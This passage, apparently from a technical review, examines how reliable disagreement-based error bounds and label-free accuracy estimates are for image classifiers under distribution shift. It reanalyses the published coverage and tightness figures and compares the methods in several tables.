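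The sampling margin accounts for about two-thirds of the logit version's average gap. Since nearly all of these bounds are valid, their mean absolute error of 14.9 points is also their average gap. Without the margin, the average gap is about 5 points, counting the gaps of violated bounds as negative. The margin must therefore average about 10 points, which is what samples of roughly 1,150 images from each population would give. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.001 widens every margin by 22%, which raised the average gap to 17.4 points and made every bound valid.

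A hospital can often shrink the margin by collecting more unlabelled images, which is cheap to do. The earlier version of the paper attributes the loosest bounds to test sets with as few as 68 images. But the margin may also hide failures of the assumption. Without the margin, 24% of the numbers fall below the true error, by 7.7 points on average. Some of these shortfalls come from sampling noise, which the margin is meant to cover. Others may come from critics that did not disagree enough, which the margin covers only by accident. Larger samples would reduce both the noise and the margin, but not the shortfalls caused by weak critics.

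The averages do not show how much each cause contributes. A shortfall of 7.7 points is large for sampling noise in a test set of several thousand images, but a little over a fifth of the shifts have fewer than 500 target images, and many of the shortfalls could come from those. Rosenfeld and Garg attribute the violations to sampling chance, not the shifts. Repeating the test with more images from the same targets would show whether they are right.

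### Fewer features and the validity score

Rosenfeld and Garg also tested whether a set of numbers even smaller than the 12 logits could replace the 2,048 features. They reduced the features to their *principal components*, the combinations along which the features vary most, and kept all of the components, then a quarter, a sixteenth and so on down to 1/128. The bounds fell at each step, but with few components left, a large share of the bounds were below the true error.

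The choice of input to the critic therefore trades coverage for tightness, and in a real deployment the developer has to make it without target labels. The case for logits rests partly on earlier work, which found that trained networks use few effective dimensions, often not many more than the number of classes. But the authors also used target labels to check that logits kept the bounds valid on these benchmarks before using them for the main results. The 98.9% coverage therefore doesn't quite come from a test on fresh shifts.

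A warning sign that needs no target labels would help with this choice. On one plotted shift, a critic with plenty of components quickly reached its highest agreement with *h* on the source, then slowly lost some of it. With very few components, agreement rose slowly and unevenly. The *validity score* measures this unevenness. If a₁, a₂, … are the rates of source agreement after each pass through the data, and the highest rate comes after pass *m*, then

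validity score = a_m / (a₁ + |a₂ − a₁| + … + |a_m − a_{m−1}|)

Agreement that rises from 0.90 to 0.95 to 0.98 gives a score of 1. Agreement that goes from 0.60 to 0.80, down to 0.70 and up to 0.85 gives 0.85/1.05 = 0.81. Any rise without a drop gives 1 however long it takes, so the score doesn't measure slowness, which was part of the pattern it was meant to capture.

The score was roughly linearly related to the gap. To use the score, a developer computes the bound with fewer and fewer components and discards results whose score falls below a threshold. The table compares this procedure with the logit bound.

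| Rule | Bound coverage | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Logits, with margin | 99% | 15 points |
| Components with a score above 0.95 | 96% | 14 points |
| Components with a score above 0.9 | 88% | 13 points |
| Components with a score above 0.8 | 73% | 10 points |

These gains are small compared with the increase in violations. Going from the first row to the third improves the mean absolute error by 2 points but raises the violation rate from 1% to 12%. The last row is slightly worse on both measures than the logit bound without its margin, which needs no score. The score was the first formula that Rosenfeld and Garg tried, and they expect that much better ones are possible. A developer would also need to set the threshold, and the coverage figures that would guide the choice come from labelled targets.

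### Which shifts the 98.9% covers

According to the paper's abstract, the condition behind the bound "holds in practice effectively 100% of the time". The coverage of 98.9% means that 89 of the 90 bounds were valid. The single violation gives a rate of 1.1%, marginally above δ. This is not evidence against the theorem, because 1.1% is the smallest nonzero rate possible with 90 predictions.

The 90 predictions appear to cover about 30 shifts, each tested with three training methods. The coverage rates and standard errors fit 90 predictions for the networks without domain-adversarial training and 60 for those with it. The first group has three training methods and the second has two, so each method has 30 targets. The eleven data sets have 43 targets if each data set's unshifted test set from the source is included, and 32 if not. Since 30 is closer to 32, this suggests that the averages leave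 out the unshifted sets. Including them would raise coverage, because any sensible bound should hold on them.

The two missing targets are probably the new hospitals in Camelyon17, the tumour data set. FMoW and VisDA also have two shifted targets each, but the paper's introduction includes both in its list of experiments and omits Camelyon17. Mishra and Liu also omit Camelyon17 when they list the image data sets from the original study. The other ten data sets have 30 shifted targets in total. If this reading is right, the headline coverage includes no medical images, although the paper lists medicine among its applications.

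The 30 targets break down as follows.

| Kind of shift | Targets | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 7 | Re-collected photographs for the four BREEDS data sets and CIFAR-10; two later periods of satellite images |
| Natural and constructed together | 4 | Re-collected photographs of other subclasses in BREEDS |
| Constructed | 19 | Other subclasses, distorted images, changes of picture style, renderings against photographs |

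Only the two satellite targets resemble the data a classifier would receive if it stayed in use while the world changed. The published averages do not break down coverage by kind of shift. Even if the seven natural targets were independent and every bound on them held, the true violation rate on natural shifts could be as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level.

Overall coverage is also less certain than it may appear from 90 predictions, because each shift is tested three times, with a different network each time. One violation in 90 independent trials is compatible with a violation rate of up to about 5%. But if the three results for each shift tend to succeed or fail together, 30 trials is a fairer count, and one violation in 30 is compatible with a rate of up to 15%.

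Rosenfeld and Garg also plot the violation rate for δ up to 0.2, and it never exceeds δ. Marchant and colleagues reran the experiment with Rosenfeld and Garg's code and found violation rates above δ when δ was small. Even a rate below δ is weak evidence for the assumption, because Hoeffding's margin is usually wider than necessary, so the bound can hold when some critics violate the assumption.

### Proving the assumption afterwards

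Once the target labels are known, the equivalence between assumption and bound can be used to check the assumption. If the measured target error is far enough below the measured source error plus discrepancy, sampling noise is an implausible explanation, and the critic's discrepancy must really exceed that of the true labels. The gap has to be at least √(2(n_S + n_T) ln(1/δ) / (n_S n_T)), which is 7.4 points with 10,000 images from each population and δ set to one in a million.

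Rosenfeld and Garg ran this test at that strict level on the shifts with at least 500 target images. It confirmed the assumption in 55.7% of cases for critics on features and 25.7% for critics on logits. They write in the introduction that the proof succeeds for "more than half the datasets", which matches only the feature version. That version has an average gap of 28 points, while the paper's headline tightness comes from the logit version.

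A case can fail the test even if the assumption holds, because the test needs a very large sample when the bound without its margin is close to the true error. If that bound is 2 points above the true error, confirming the assumption takes about 138,000 images from each population. The result therefore supports the assumption mainly where the bound is loose.

### How many of the bounds were vacuous

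Rosenfeld and Garg describe their bounds as consistently non-vacuous, even where accuracy fell by as much as 70%, but they don't report how many bounds reached 100%. They also don't compare the bounds with the error from random guessing or from always predicting the most common class. The average gaps between bound and error allow only a rough check. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 25%, its target error is 75%. Adding the average gap of 14.9 points puts the logit bound at about 90%, but the feature version's average gap of 28.1 points would put that bound above 100%.

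On these data sets, it makes little difference whether a bound counts as vacuous when it reaches 1 or when it reaches the error rate of guessing. Without Camelyon17, every data set has at least ten classes, so guessing has an error rate of at least 90%, and the two definitions differ only for bounds between that rate and 1. The bound in the example above is a borderline case because it is about 90%, the error rate of guessing among the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

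Comparing a bound with the error from always predicting the most common class requires the class frequencies for each target. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have equally many images in every class, so this baseline does no better there than random guessing. On targets with uneven classes, such as the satellite images, the baseline error is lower than that of guessing, and more bounds could fail to fall below it. With two classes, both baselines have an error of 50% or less, so an average gap of 15 points between the bound and the true error would leave the bound above both whenever the true error exceeded 35%.

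## Where disagreement bounds are violated, and attempts to tighten them

Based only on the assumption behind Dis², Rosenfeld and Garg predicted that the bound would likely be less reliable for networks with domain-adversarial training, because that training limits how much critics can disagree with the classifier.

### Networks trained to make source and target look alike

Domain-adversarial training fits a second model, the discriminator, to predict from the network's features whether an image comes from the source or the target, and trains the network to make those predictions inaccurate. DANN is the best-known method of this kind, and CDAN is a variant whose discriminator also receives the network's class predictions.

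Any critic can serve as a discriminator. It labels an image "target" if the critic disagrees with the classifier *h* and "source" if they agree. On equal numbers of source and target images, its accuracy is half the rate of agreement on the source plus half the rate of disagreement on the target, which comes to

accuracy = (1 + Δ) / 2

where Δ is the critic's disagreement discrepancy. A critic with a discrepancy of 0.4 therefore gives a discriminator that is right 70% of the time. Conversely, if the features are so similar that no discriminator can exceed 55%, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.10. With a source error of 5%, the bound is then at most 15% plus the sampling margin, however high the true target error is.

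The example from Zhao and colleagues is the extreme case. After their transformation, source and target inputs are spread evenly over the same interval, so every critic that works on the transformed inputs has a discrepancy of 0. The classifier also has no source error, so the bound is just the sampling margin, but the classifier's target error is 100%. A single rule still labels all the original inputs correctly, as Rosenfeld and Garg's theorem requires. No such critic can approximate that rule, because the transformation removed the information the rule needs.

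Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 60 predictions for networks trained with DANN or CDAN. The logit version held for 75% of them, compared with 98.9% for other networks, and when it failed, it was too low by 5.3 points on average. The feature version always held, with a mean absolute error of 19.2 points, compared with 28.1 points for the other networks.

Much of the logit version's remaining coverage came from the sampling margin. Without the margin, only 42% of the bounds were valid, and the published averages imply that they were about 4 points below the true error on average. With the margin, they were about 7 points above it. Collecting more images would shrink the margin and so could lower coverage.

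Developers who used domain-adversarial training can switch to the feature version, but a hospital that buys a finished network may not know whether it was trained that way.

### How the training loss can miss disagreement

The critic can also miss the largest discrepancy because of the loss used to train it. Marchant and colleagues proved that this can happen with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss when there are more than two classes.

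Suppose that an input is *r* times as common in the source as in the target. If the critic disagrees with *h* there, the discrepancy gains the input's share of the target and loses its share of the source. Disagreeing therefore increases the discrepancy whenever *r* is below 1. The training losses lead to a different cutoff. When the critic scores all *K* classes equally, the agreement loss pushes the score of *h*'s class up with a strength of *r*(*K* − 1)/*K*, while the disagreement loss pushes it down with a strength of 1/2. The critic ends up agreeing with *h* whenever

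*r* > *K* / (2*K* − 2)

The cutoff is 1 with two classes, which is correct, but it falls to 0.56 with ten and approaches 0.5 as the number of classes grows. On inputs with *r* between the cutoff and 1, the best critic would disagree with *h*, but a critic that minimises the loss agrees with it.

For example, suppose that in a ten-class task, inputs with *r* = 0.7 make up 30% of the target and 21% of the source. Disagreeing on all of them would add 9 points to the discrepancy. A critic that perfectly minimises the loss agrees on all of them, so the bound is 9 points lower than it would be with the best critic.

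This analysis leaves out the division by ln 2 in Rosenfeld and Garg's published definition of the loss. Including it increases the downward push from 0.5 to 0.72 and raises the ten-class cutoff to 0.80, which shrinks the affected region but does not eliminate it. With three classes, the cutoff rises above 1, and the critic then disagrees on some inputs where it should agree.

### A replacement loss

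Marchant and colleagues propose a different disagreement loss. If *p* is the probability that the critic gives to the class that *h* predicts, the new loss is

−ln(1 − *p*)

Rosenfeld and Garg's loss averages the scores of all the other classes, although raising just one of them is enough for the critic to disagree. The new loss depends only on *p*. Its combination with the usual agreement loss is lowest at *p* = *r*/(1 + *r*), which is above one half exactly when *r* is above 1. With two classes, the old and new losses are the same apart from the ln 2 factor, so the change does not help the tumour classifier.

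Marchant and colleagues present a proof that minimising the new loss finds the largest discrepancy for any number of classes, given unlimited data and unrestricted critics. The proof appears to have a gap for more than two classes. If *r* is 2/3, the critic should disagree with *h*, and the loss is lowest at *p* = 0.4. With three classes, the critic can reach this minimum while giving each of the other two classes probability 0.3. The class that *h* predicts is then still the most probable, so the critic agrees with *h*.

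In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg had made a related objection to a loss from earlier work that is algebraically identical to the new one: it can be lower than the rate of agreement. With 100 classes that all have a probability near 1%, the loss is about 0.01 even if *h*'s class is slightly ahead on every input. In their experiments, this loss gave very large discrepancies on some shifts, but smaller ones on average than their own loss did.

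Even without this gap, the proof would not show that the loss works for the critics used in practice. An unrestricted critic can disagree with *h* on exactly those inputs that are more common in the target than in the source. Its discrepancy then equals the total variation distance between the two populations, so the bound is vacuous if every patch from a new hospital has a recognisable stain. Dis² gives smaller bounds because its critics are linear, but Marchant and colleagues leave open whether their loss finds the best critic in a restricted class.

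### The replication

Marchant and colleagues reran the 2023 experiment and compared the two losses on 130 combinations of a shift and a trained network. The new loss gave the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. This differs from the 2023 result, but the two comparisons measure different things, since a loss can give the larger discrepancy in most cases and still have the lower average. Developers don't have to choose between the losses in advance. Rosenfeld and Garg suggest using one part of the held-out data to pick the better critic and the rest to measure its discrepancy.

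At small δ, violation rates exceeded δ with both losses. They did not in Rosenfeld and Garg's own plot, which left out the domain-adversarial networks. The 130 combinations include these networks, and Marchant and colleagues report 13 violations among them with the old loss and 6 with the new one.

If the five training methods contributed equally, 52 of the combinations are domain-adversarial. Thirteen violations out of 52 is 25%, the same rate that Rosenfeld and Garg found. If the plotted rates cover all 130 combinations, the domain-adversarial violations alone give an overall rate of 10% with the old loss and about 5% with the new one. Domain-adversarial training could therefore explain why both rates exceed a δ of 0.01. But Marchant and colleagues give no count for the other networks, so some of the excess may come from those networks.

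### What a better search does to tightness

A critic that finds more disagreement raises the bound, which makes it more likely to hold but less informative. Marchant and colleagues list bounds for 17 shifts, using new networks they trained only on labelled source images. They compare the two losses with a third from earlier work on detecting harmful shifts. The table summarises their figures, with gaps shown as negative where the bound is violated.

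| Loss used to train the critic | Valid bounds | Average gap | Bounds at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from shift detection | 12 of 17 | 8 points | 0 |
| Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | 17 of 17 | 32 points | 3 |
| New loss | 16 of 17 | 41 points | 7 |

The loss from shift detection gives by far the smallest average gap, but five of its bounds are below the true error. One of the new loss's bounds is also too low, by 2 points, on a BREEDS data set where training with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss happened to produce a better critic. Marchant and colleagues warn against comparisons on single shifts, because they computed each bound only once.

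The extra safety made the bounds looser on CIFAR-100. The true error was between 30% and 36% under three kinds of image distortion. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave bounds between 84% and 94%, already too loose for most purposes, and the new loss gave 100% each time.

Rosenfeld and Garg's loss also has an average gap about twice the 15 points they published. The comparison is not exact, because it uses new networks and a different selection of shifts. Still, it suggests that the published tightness may not carry over to new networks.

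### Target images altered to defeat the bound

The case for Dis² rests partly on the observation that nobody chooses the target data to make the classifier fail. Marchant and colleagues tested the bound on data altered for that purpose, making small changes to some of the target images to increase the classifier's error without increasing the bound.

On the re-collected version of CIFAR-10, altering half the images raised the true error from 9% to 36%. The bound from Rosenfeld and Garg's loss rose only from 19% to 20%, and the bound from the new loss stayed at about 29%. Altering half the images pushed the true error above the bound on at least nine of the 17 shifts with the old loss and at least four with the new one. The new loss did better even though the alterations were designed against it, but its bounds were also higher before the alterations.

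This kind of failure matters most where people have a reason to deceive the classifier, as with spam or fraud. A good record on ordinary shifts is little evidence that the assumption holds in those settings.

### Ignoring disagreement where the domains overlap

Mishra and Liu have the opposite concern, that the critics in Dis² disagree too much. Dis² trains the critic to agree with *h* on source inputs and disagree on target inputs, even for inputs that are common in both. Mishra and Liu say this conflict makes training unstable and the critic too pessimistic. They expect *h* to do about as well on these shared inputs in the target as in the source, so they see no reason for a critic to disagree there.

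Their method, Overlap-aware Disagreement Discrepancy (ODD), defines the overlap as the set of inputs whose probability density exceeds a chosen value in both populations. It counts disagreement only outside this set:

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + discrepancy outside the overlap + sampling margin

The bound relies on the Dis² assumption outside the overlap and on a new assumption inside it. The new assumption is that the fraction of all target cases that are both in the overlap and misclassified is no larger than the corresponding fraction of all source cases.

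Covariate shift does not guarantee the new assumption. In the invented staining example, dark and pale patches are both common at both hospitals, so all patches lie in the overlap. The assumption then requires the target error to be no higher than the source error, but the target error is 23% and the source error is 20%, even though covariate shift holds exactly. ODD's bound is 20% plus the sampling margin, so it is violated once there is enough data to bring the margin below 3 points. A Dis² critic could disagree with the classifier on all the dark patches, which make up 84% of the target and 60% of the source. The discrepancy would then be 0.24, giving a valid bound of 44%.

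Mishra and Liu's evidence for the assumption comes from 4,000 synthetic data sets with two-dimensional inputs. The difference between the target and source shares stayed close to 0 on average. This supports using ODD as an estimate, but an upper bound requires the difference to be at most 0 on the shift in question.

### The role of the domain classifier

Densities are hard to estimate for images, so Mishra and Liu instead train a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target cases. While training the critic, they multiply each target case's disagreement loss by the domain classifier's probability that the case comes from the target. A case that looks equally typical of both populations gets a weight of one half, and one that clearly belongs to the target gets a weight close to one.

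If these probabilities are exact, a critic that perfectly optimises the weighted objective disagrees with *h* only on inputs at least 1.62 times as common in the target as in the source. For Dis², the threshold is 1. If the domain classifier completely separates the populations, all the weights are close to 1 and ODD gives nearly the same result as Dis².

An inaccurate domain classifier can make the bound too low. If it fails to learn a real difference between two hospitals, it gives every patch a probability near one half. Training then pushes the critic less strongly to disagree, and the bound falls even though the shift hasn't changed. Mishra and Liu acknowledge that the probabilities may be badly calibrated and that they depend on how the domain classifier is trained.

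Mishra and Liu point out that ODD's gain over Dis² comes from training critics that disagree less, and that its theorem does not give a tighter bound for the same critic.

### ODD compared with Dis²

Mishra and Liu ran both methods with δ = 0.01 on the networks that Rosenfeld and Garg released. Each cell gives bound coverage, followed by the mean absolute error in points.

| Version | Dis², other networks | ODD, other networks | Dis², domain-adversarial | ODD, domain-adversarial |
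|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 100%, 28.4 | 98.9%, 25.4 | 100%, 18.9 | 93.3%, 16.6 |
| Critic on logits | 98.9%, 15.3 | 93.4%, 11.9 | 75.0%, 8.8 | 73.3%, 7.4 |
| Logits, no sampling margin | 68.1%, 10.0 | 49.5%, 9.4 | 28.3%, 9.4 | 20.0%, 10.1 |

For the logit version on ordinary networks, ODD reduced the mean absolute error by about 3 points compared with Dis² but raised the violation rate from 1.1% to 6.6%. The ODD violations were small, averaging 2.9 points. The rates are consistent with one violation for Dis² and six for ODD out of 91 predictions, although the paper's text counts 94. The text also describes the feature version of ODD as always valid, while the table shows one violation for ordinary networks and four for domain-adversarial ones.

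A violation rate of 6.6% is well above the 1% that the theorem allows. Several of the six violations may come from the same shift, because each shift appears with three training methods. But even if all six came from only two of the 30 image shifts, a true rate of 1% would produce violations on two or more shifts only about 4% of the time. Mishra and Liu suspect that the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

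Without the sampling margin, about half of the ODD values fall below the true error and the average gap is only about 1 point, so ODD behaves like an estimate of the error rather than an upper bound. The margin accounts for nearly half of ODD's coverage.

It would be fairer to compare the two methods' coverage at equal tightness. The ODD bound is about 4 points lower than the Dis² bound on average. Raising δ from 0.01 to about 0.15 would lower the Dis² bound by the same amount, without relying on the overlap assumption. If that gave the same coverage as ODD, ODD would have no advantage.

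Domain-adversarial training is a particular problem for ODD because it makes the populations look alike whether or not the classifier still works. The domain classifier then detects a large overlap, which reduces the disagreement further. On networks trained this way, with critics on logits, ODD's bound fell short by an average of 7.4 points when it was violated, compared with 5.0 for Dis².

Mishra and Liu also report a test on online comments labelled as toxic or not. The target consists of comments tagged as referring to Black people, and the source is the rest. The classifier's error rose from about 25% on the source to 35% on the target. Dis² gave a bound of about 42% and ODD one of about 37%, so both were valid and ODD was much closer. But with roughly 9,000 validation comments from each population, the sampling margin is about 3.6 points, and without it ODD's bound would have been slightly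 below the true error.

### Which changes a developer can check

A better search for critics raises the bound, while ODD lowers it. Only the better search can be checked without target labels, because a developer can measure on held-out inputs whether one loss produces a critic with a larger discrepancy than another. Using the better critic adds no assumption about the labels and makes the existing assumption easier to satisfy.

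ODD gives a smaller error bound because its critic disagrees less where the populations overlap. Checking whether the classifier is as accurate there as on the source would require the missing labels. The domain classifier gives evidence of how similar the inputs are, but as the staining example shows, a classifier can make more errors at a new hospital even if every patch there is of a familiar kind.

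## What uncertified accuracy estimates achieve on the same shifts

A developer who doesn't need a guarantee can use an estimate instead of a bound. Rosenfeld and Garg tested four estimates on the same shifts and networks as Dis², so their results show how much accuracy a developer gives up to get the guarantee.

### From confidence to an error figure

A classifier's *confidence* in a case is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. All four estimates start from these probabilities.

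*Average confidence* (AC) treats the probabilities as correct. If the average confidence on the target is 81%, the estimated error is 19%.

*Difference of confidences* (DoC) estimates target error by adding the drop in average confidence from source to target to the measured source error. This estimate exceeds AC by the classifier's overconfidence on the source, which is its average confidence there minus its accuracy. Before computing the estimates, Rosenfeld and Garg applied *temperature scaling*, which divides the network's logits by a single number chosen to make the probabilities fit the labelled source data. This removes most of the overconfidence on the source, so AC and DoC give similar results.

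*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in 2022, counts cases instead of averaging probabilities. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error. The estimated target error is the share of target cases below the same threshold. The table shows ten invented source patches and ten invented target patches, with each set sorted by confidence.

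| Source confidence | Source prediction | Target confidence | Target prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 0.99 | right |
| 0.98 | right | 0.97 | wrong |
| 0.97 | right | 0.96 | right |
| 0.95 | right | 0.92 | right |
| 0.93 | right | 0.88 | wrong |
| 0.90 | right | 0.81 | right |
| 0.86 | wrong | 0.74 | wrong |
| 0.80 | right | 0.70 | right |
| 0.71 | right | 0.62 | wrong |
| 0.58 | wrong | 0.55 | wrong |

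The source error is 20%, so the threshold must have two source patches below it, and 0.75 meets this condition. Four target patches lie below 0.75, so the estimated target error is 40%. AC gives 19% and DoC gives 25%. The true target error is 50%.

ATC gives the right number of errors whenever as many wrong predictions fall above the threshold as correct ones fall below it, even if it misidentifies which predictions are wrong. The source has one of each (0.86 and 0.71). The target has two errors above the threshold (0.97 and 0.88) but only one correct prediction below it (0.70), so ATC's error estimate is one patch too low. The developer cannot see this without the last column.

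*Confidence optimal transport* (COT) also accounts for class frequencies. It pairs the target cases' predicted probabilities with labels from the source sample so as to minimise the total distance between them, and estimates the error as half the average distance. Pairing a confident prediction with its own class adds almost nothing to the estimate. But if the classifier predicts tumours in 80% of target patches and only half of the source labels are tumours, 30% of the patches are paired with "normal", which raises the estimate however confident the classifier is. This helps if the classifier has started to overpredict tumours, but if tumours really are more common at the new hospital, COT counts the change as error.

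### How often the estimates were too low

The table gives the results for networks without domain-adversarial training. The last column is the average of the estimate minus the true error, which can be calculated from the other three columns.

| Estimate | Mean absolute error | Bound coverage | Average shortfall when too low | Average difference from true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 10.6 points | 12% | 11.8 points | −10.1 points |
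| DoC | 10.5 points | 17% | 12.2 points | −9.9 points |
| ATC | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points | −5.1 points |
| COT | 6.9 points | 26% | 8.5 points | −5.8 points |

ATC and COT came much closer to the true error than Dis² with logit critics, which had a mean absolute error of about 15 points. Using Dis² to get a guarantee adds about 8 points to the mean absolute error.

These four estimates fell below the true error on 70% to 88% of the predictions, whereas an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low would do so on about half. The best coverage, 30%, amounts to about 9 shifts out of 30, and such an estimate would cover 9 or fewer only about 2% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg's figures imply that the estimates were too low by 5 to 10 points on average, and that shortfalls account for nearly all of AC's mean absolute error, although they call earlier estimates accurate on average.

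The likely cause is that networks stay confident on inputs unlike their training data. Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence on the source data, but Rosenfeld and Garg cite evidence that the correction does not carry over to new populations. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves that a perfect method for predicting accuracy on arbitrary data could be used to calibrate the classifier's probabilities there, and vice versa. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as calibrating on the target without labels.

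The same overconfidence can explain why the shortfall grows with the true error. Suppose that a network's accuracy falls from 95% to 50% while its average confidence falls from 95% to 80%. AC then estimates the error at 20% when it is actually 50%, a shortfall of 30 points. If accuracy had fallen only to 90% and confidence to 92%, the shortfall would be 2 points. The estimates therefore understate error most for the classifiers that a hospital most needs to reject.

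The estimates were worse on networks trained with domain-adversarial training, where AC and DoC reached the true error in 1 of 60 predictions, and ATC and COT in 11.

### Adding a margin learned on other data sets

If estimates are usually too low, a developer could add a fixed number of points to each. Rosenfeld and Garg tested this by leaving out one data set at a time. They found the smallest addition that gave the desired bound coverage on the others, then applied it to the one left out.

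| Estimate | Desired coverage | Coverage reached | Mean absolute error | Average shortfall when violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 90% | 90.0% | 11.7 points | 7.2 points |
| ATC | 95% | 94.4% | 15.0 points | 8.8 points |
| ATC | 99% | 97.8% | 30.9 points | 12.7 points |
| COT | 90% | 87.8% | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |
| COT | 95% | 94.4% | 14.0 points | 6.5 points |
| COT | 99% | 95.6% | 23.2 points | 4.8 points |

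At the two lower levels this worked fairly well. Rosenfeld and Garg write that the adjusted estimates have a higher mean absolute error than Dis², but for ATC and COT that is true only at the 99% level. At 95%, ATC matches Dis² and COT's error is a point lower. However, COT with this margin was too low in five of 90 predictions, by 6.5 points on average, while Dis² was too low in one, by 0.1 points.

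The approach reaches its limit at the 99% level, because leaving out one data set leaves only about 80 predictions. Covering 99% of 80 predictions allows no violations, so the worst shortfall sets the margin. The published averages imply that the margin grew from about 19 points at the 95% level to 29 for COT and 35 for ATC, assuming that no estimate was capped at 100%. Even with the larger margin, COT fell short in four predictions, because some data sets had worse shortfalls than any in the others.

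Multiplying the estimates by a learned factor gave similar coverage, but with a higher mean absolute error at every level for both methods, even though a factor seems better suited to shortfalls that grow with the error.

The procedure is close to split conformal prediction, with whole data sets in place of single cases, and its guarantee likewise holds only if the new data set is exchangeable with the old ones. A margin computed from fog, sketches and product photographs applies to more shifts of that sort, but a hospital has no particular reason to think that a new stain is one of them. If the margin covers the largest shortfall on ten past data sets, the shortfall on an eleventh can exceed it with probability up to one in eleven. A 99% guarantee would require 99 labeled past data sets.

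Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't help either. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that an adjusted estimate would still fail on almost the same shifts, because the failures come from the shift rather than from sampling error.

Simulated shifts can sometimes replace past ones. Moreo used a version of DoC that learns from labelled validation samples how confidence relates to accuracy. For label shift on ten tabular data sets, Moreo created suitable samples by changing the proportions of the two classes in the source data. For shifts between film reviews and business reviews, realistic samples would have required labels from the target, so the method learned only from unshifted samples.

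### Agreement between networks

Another family of estimates uses a second network instead of confidence. In *generalised disagreement equality* (GDE), the developer trains two networks of the same design from different random starting points and uses their rate of disagreement on the target data as the error estimate. Unlike the critic in Dis², the second network is not trained to disagree with the first.

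With two classes, the average error of the two networks is half their disagreement rate plus their joint error, by the identity from the PAC-Bayes bounds. GDE uses the disagreement rate as its estimate, so it is correct only if the joint error is also half the disagreement rate. If a new stain causes both networks to misclassify the same 20% of patches and they classify the rest correctly, they never disagree, and the GDE estimate is 0% when the true error is 20%.

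*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares GDE with the confidence-based estimates on ten image data sets, using several network designs, three random seeds and networks saved at different points in training. It also proposes FRAP, which blends the classifier's class probabilities with those of CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images and their captions. FRAP then measures how well the classifier agrees with the blend on each image and applies a threshold set on source data, as in ATC. The table gives mean absolute errors in points, with ATC in its entropy version. The two BREEDS rows are averages over the four BREEDS data sets, and their targets include distorted as well as re-collected images.

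| Target | AC | DoC | ATC | COT | GDE | FRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet, re-collected photographs and sketches | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| FMoW, later satellite images | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| BREEDS, same subclasses | 10.1 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| BREEDS, new subclasses | 20.2 | 20.8 | 8.5 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 5.9 |
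| Average of all 18 groups of targets | 12.3 | 12.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 6.5 |

GDE had the largest average error of the six, yet it beat all the confidence-based estimates on re-collected CIFAR-10. COT was the best of the six on BREEDS targets with familiar subclasses, but its error tripled when the subclasses were new, and it was the worst on satellite images. A developer would have to know which of these shifts the new data resembled before choosing a method.

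FRAP's advantage over ATC comes only partly from CLIP. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's output with random probabilities, FRAP's average error was 8.1 points, still slightly lower than ATC's. CLIP's information about the images therefore accounts for about 1.6 points of the improvement.

One result casts some doubt on the CIFAR figures. Li and colleagues list CIFAR-100's standard test set as its natural shift, but that set comes from the same population as the training data. ATC should be almost exact there if its threshold comes from source images that the network has not seen, but its estimate was off by 13 points. Perhaps the threshold came from training images.

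### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) reports much smaller errors on re-collected CIFAR-10 images. Of AC, DoC, ATC and COT, ATC was the most accurate on both re-collections, off by 1.3 points on one and 4.6 on the other. On Amazon product reviews, with two groups of reviews as targets, ATC was the worst of the four, off by 5.9 and 5.8 points, while DoC was off by 2.2 and 2.7. The paper's own method learns which regions of the logits tend to go with correct predictions. The version that did better on the reviews was off by about 1 point on both groups.

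ATC uses one threshold for every class, which can go wrong if the classifier was trained on far more examples of some classes than of others. It then tends to be overconfident when it predicts a common class and underconfident when it predicts a rare one. These errors can cancel out on the source and then stop cancelling when the mix of classes changes. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, tested separate settings for each predicted class on 197 shifts, 190 with distorted CIFAR images and seven with skin images from other institutions. Separate thresholds reduced ATC's mean absolute error from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and from 4.5 to 2.9 when temperature scaling was applied first. On a target made up of only the two rarest classes, the average error over the methods tested fell by more, from 27.0 to 21.7 points, but the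 estimates were still poor.

These three studies report the size of the errors but not their direction, so they don't show how often an estimate is below the true value.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison, covering ten methods, 29 shifted data sets and 1,444 trained networks. The methods include ATC, DoC, COT and *agreement-on-the-line*. In many collections of networks, target accuracy plotted against source accuracy falls close to a straight line, and the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the target and source data fall close to the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so a developer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

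Yu and colleagues measured how closely the ranking by each method's scores matched the ranking by true performance. Most methods did well on artificially distorted images and generally failed on natural shifts, which here include new camera locations, different demographic groups and satellite images from later years. Ranking is an easier test than the ones above, since a method whose estimates were always 20 points too low would still rank perfectly. A learned margin adds the same number of points to every estimate, so it cannot correct a wrong ranking. Where the ranking is wrong, a margin large enough for the worst network will be too large for others that are more accurate.

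## Evidence from hospital data

Label-free estimates did worst on natural shifts, the kind that hospitals face. Few clinical studies test bounds on such shifts, and most produce an estimate, a ranking of models or an alarm instead. Rosenfeld and Garg's study of the disagreement bound includes one hospital data set but gives no separate result for it.

### Camelyon17 by hospital

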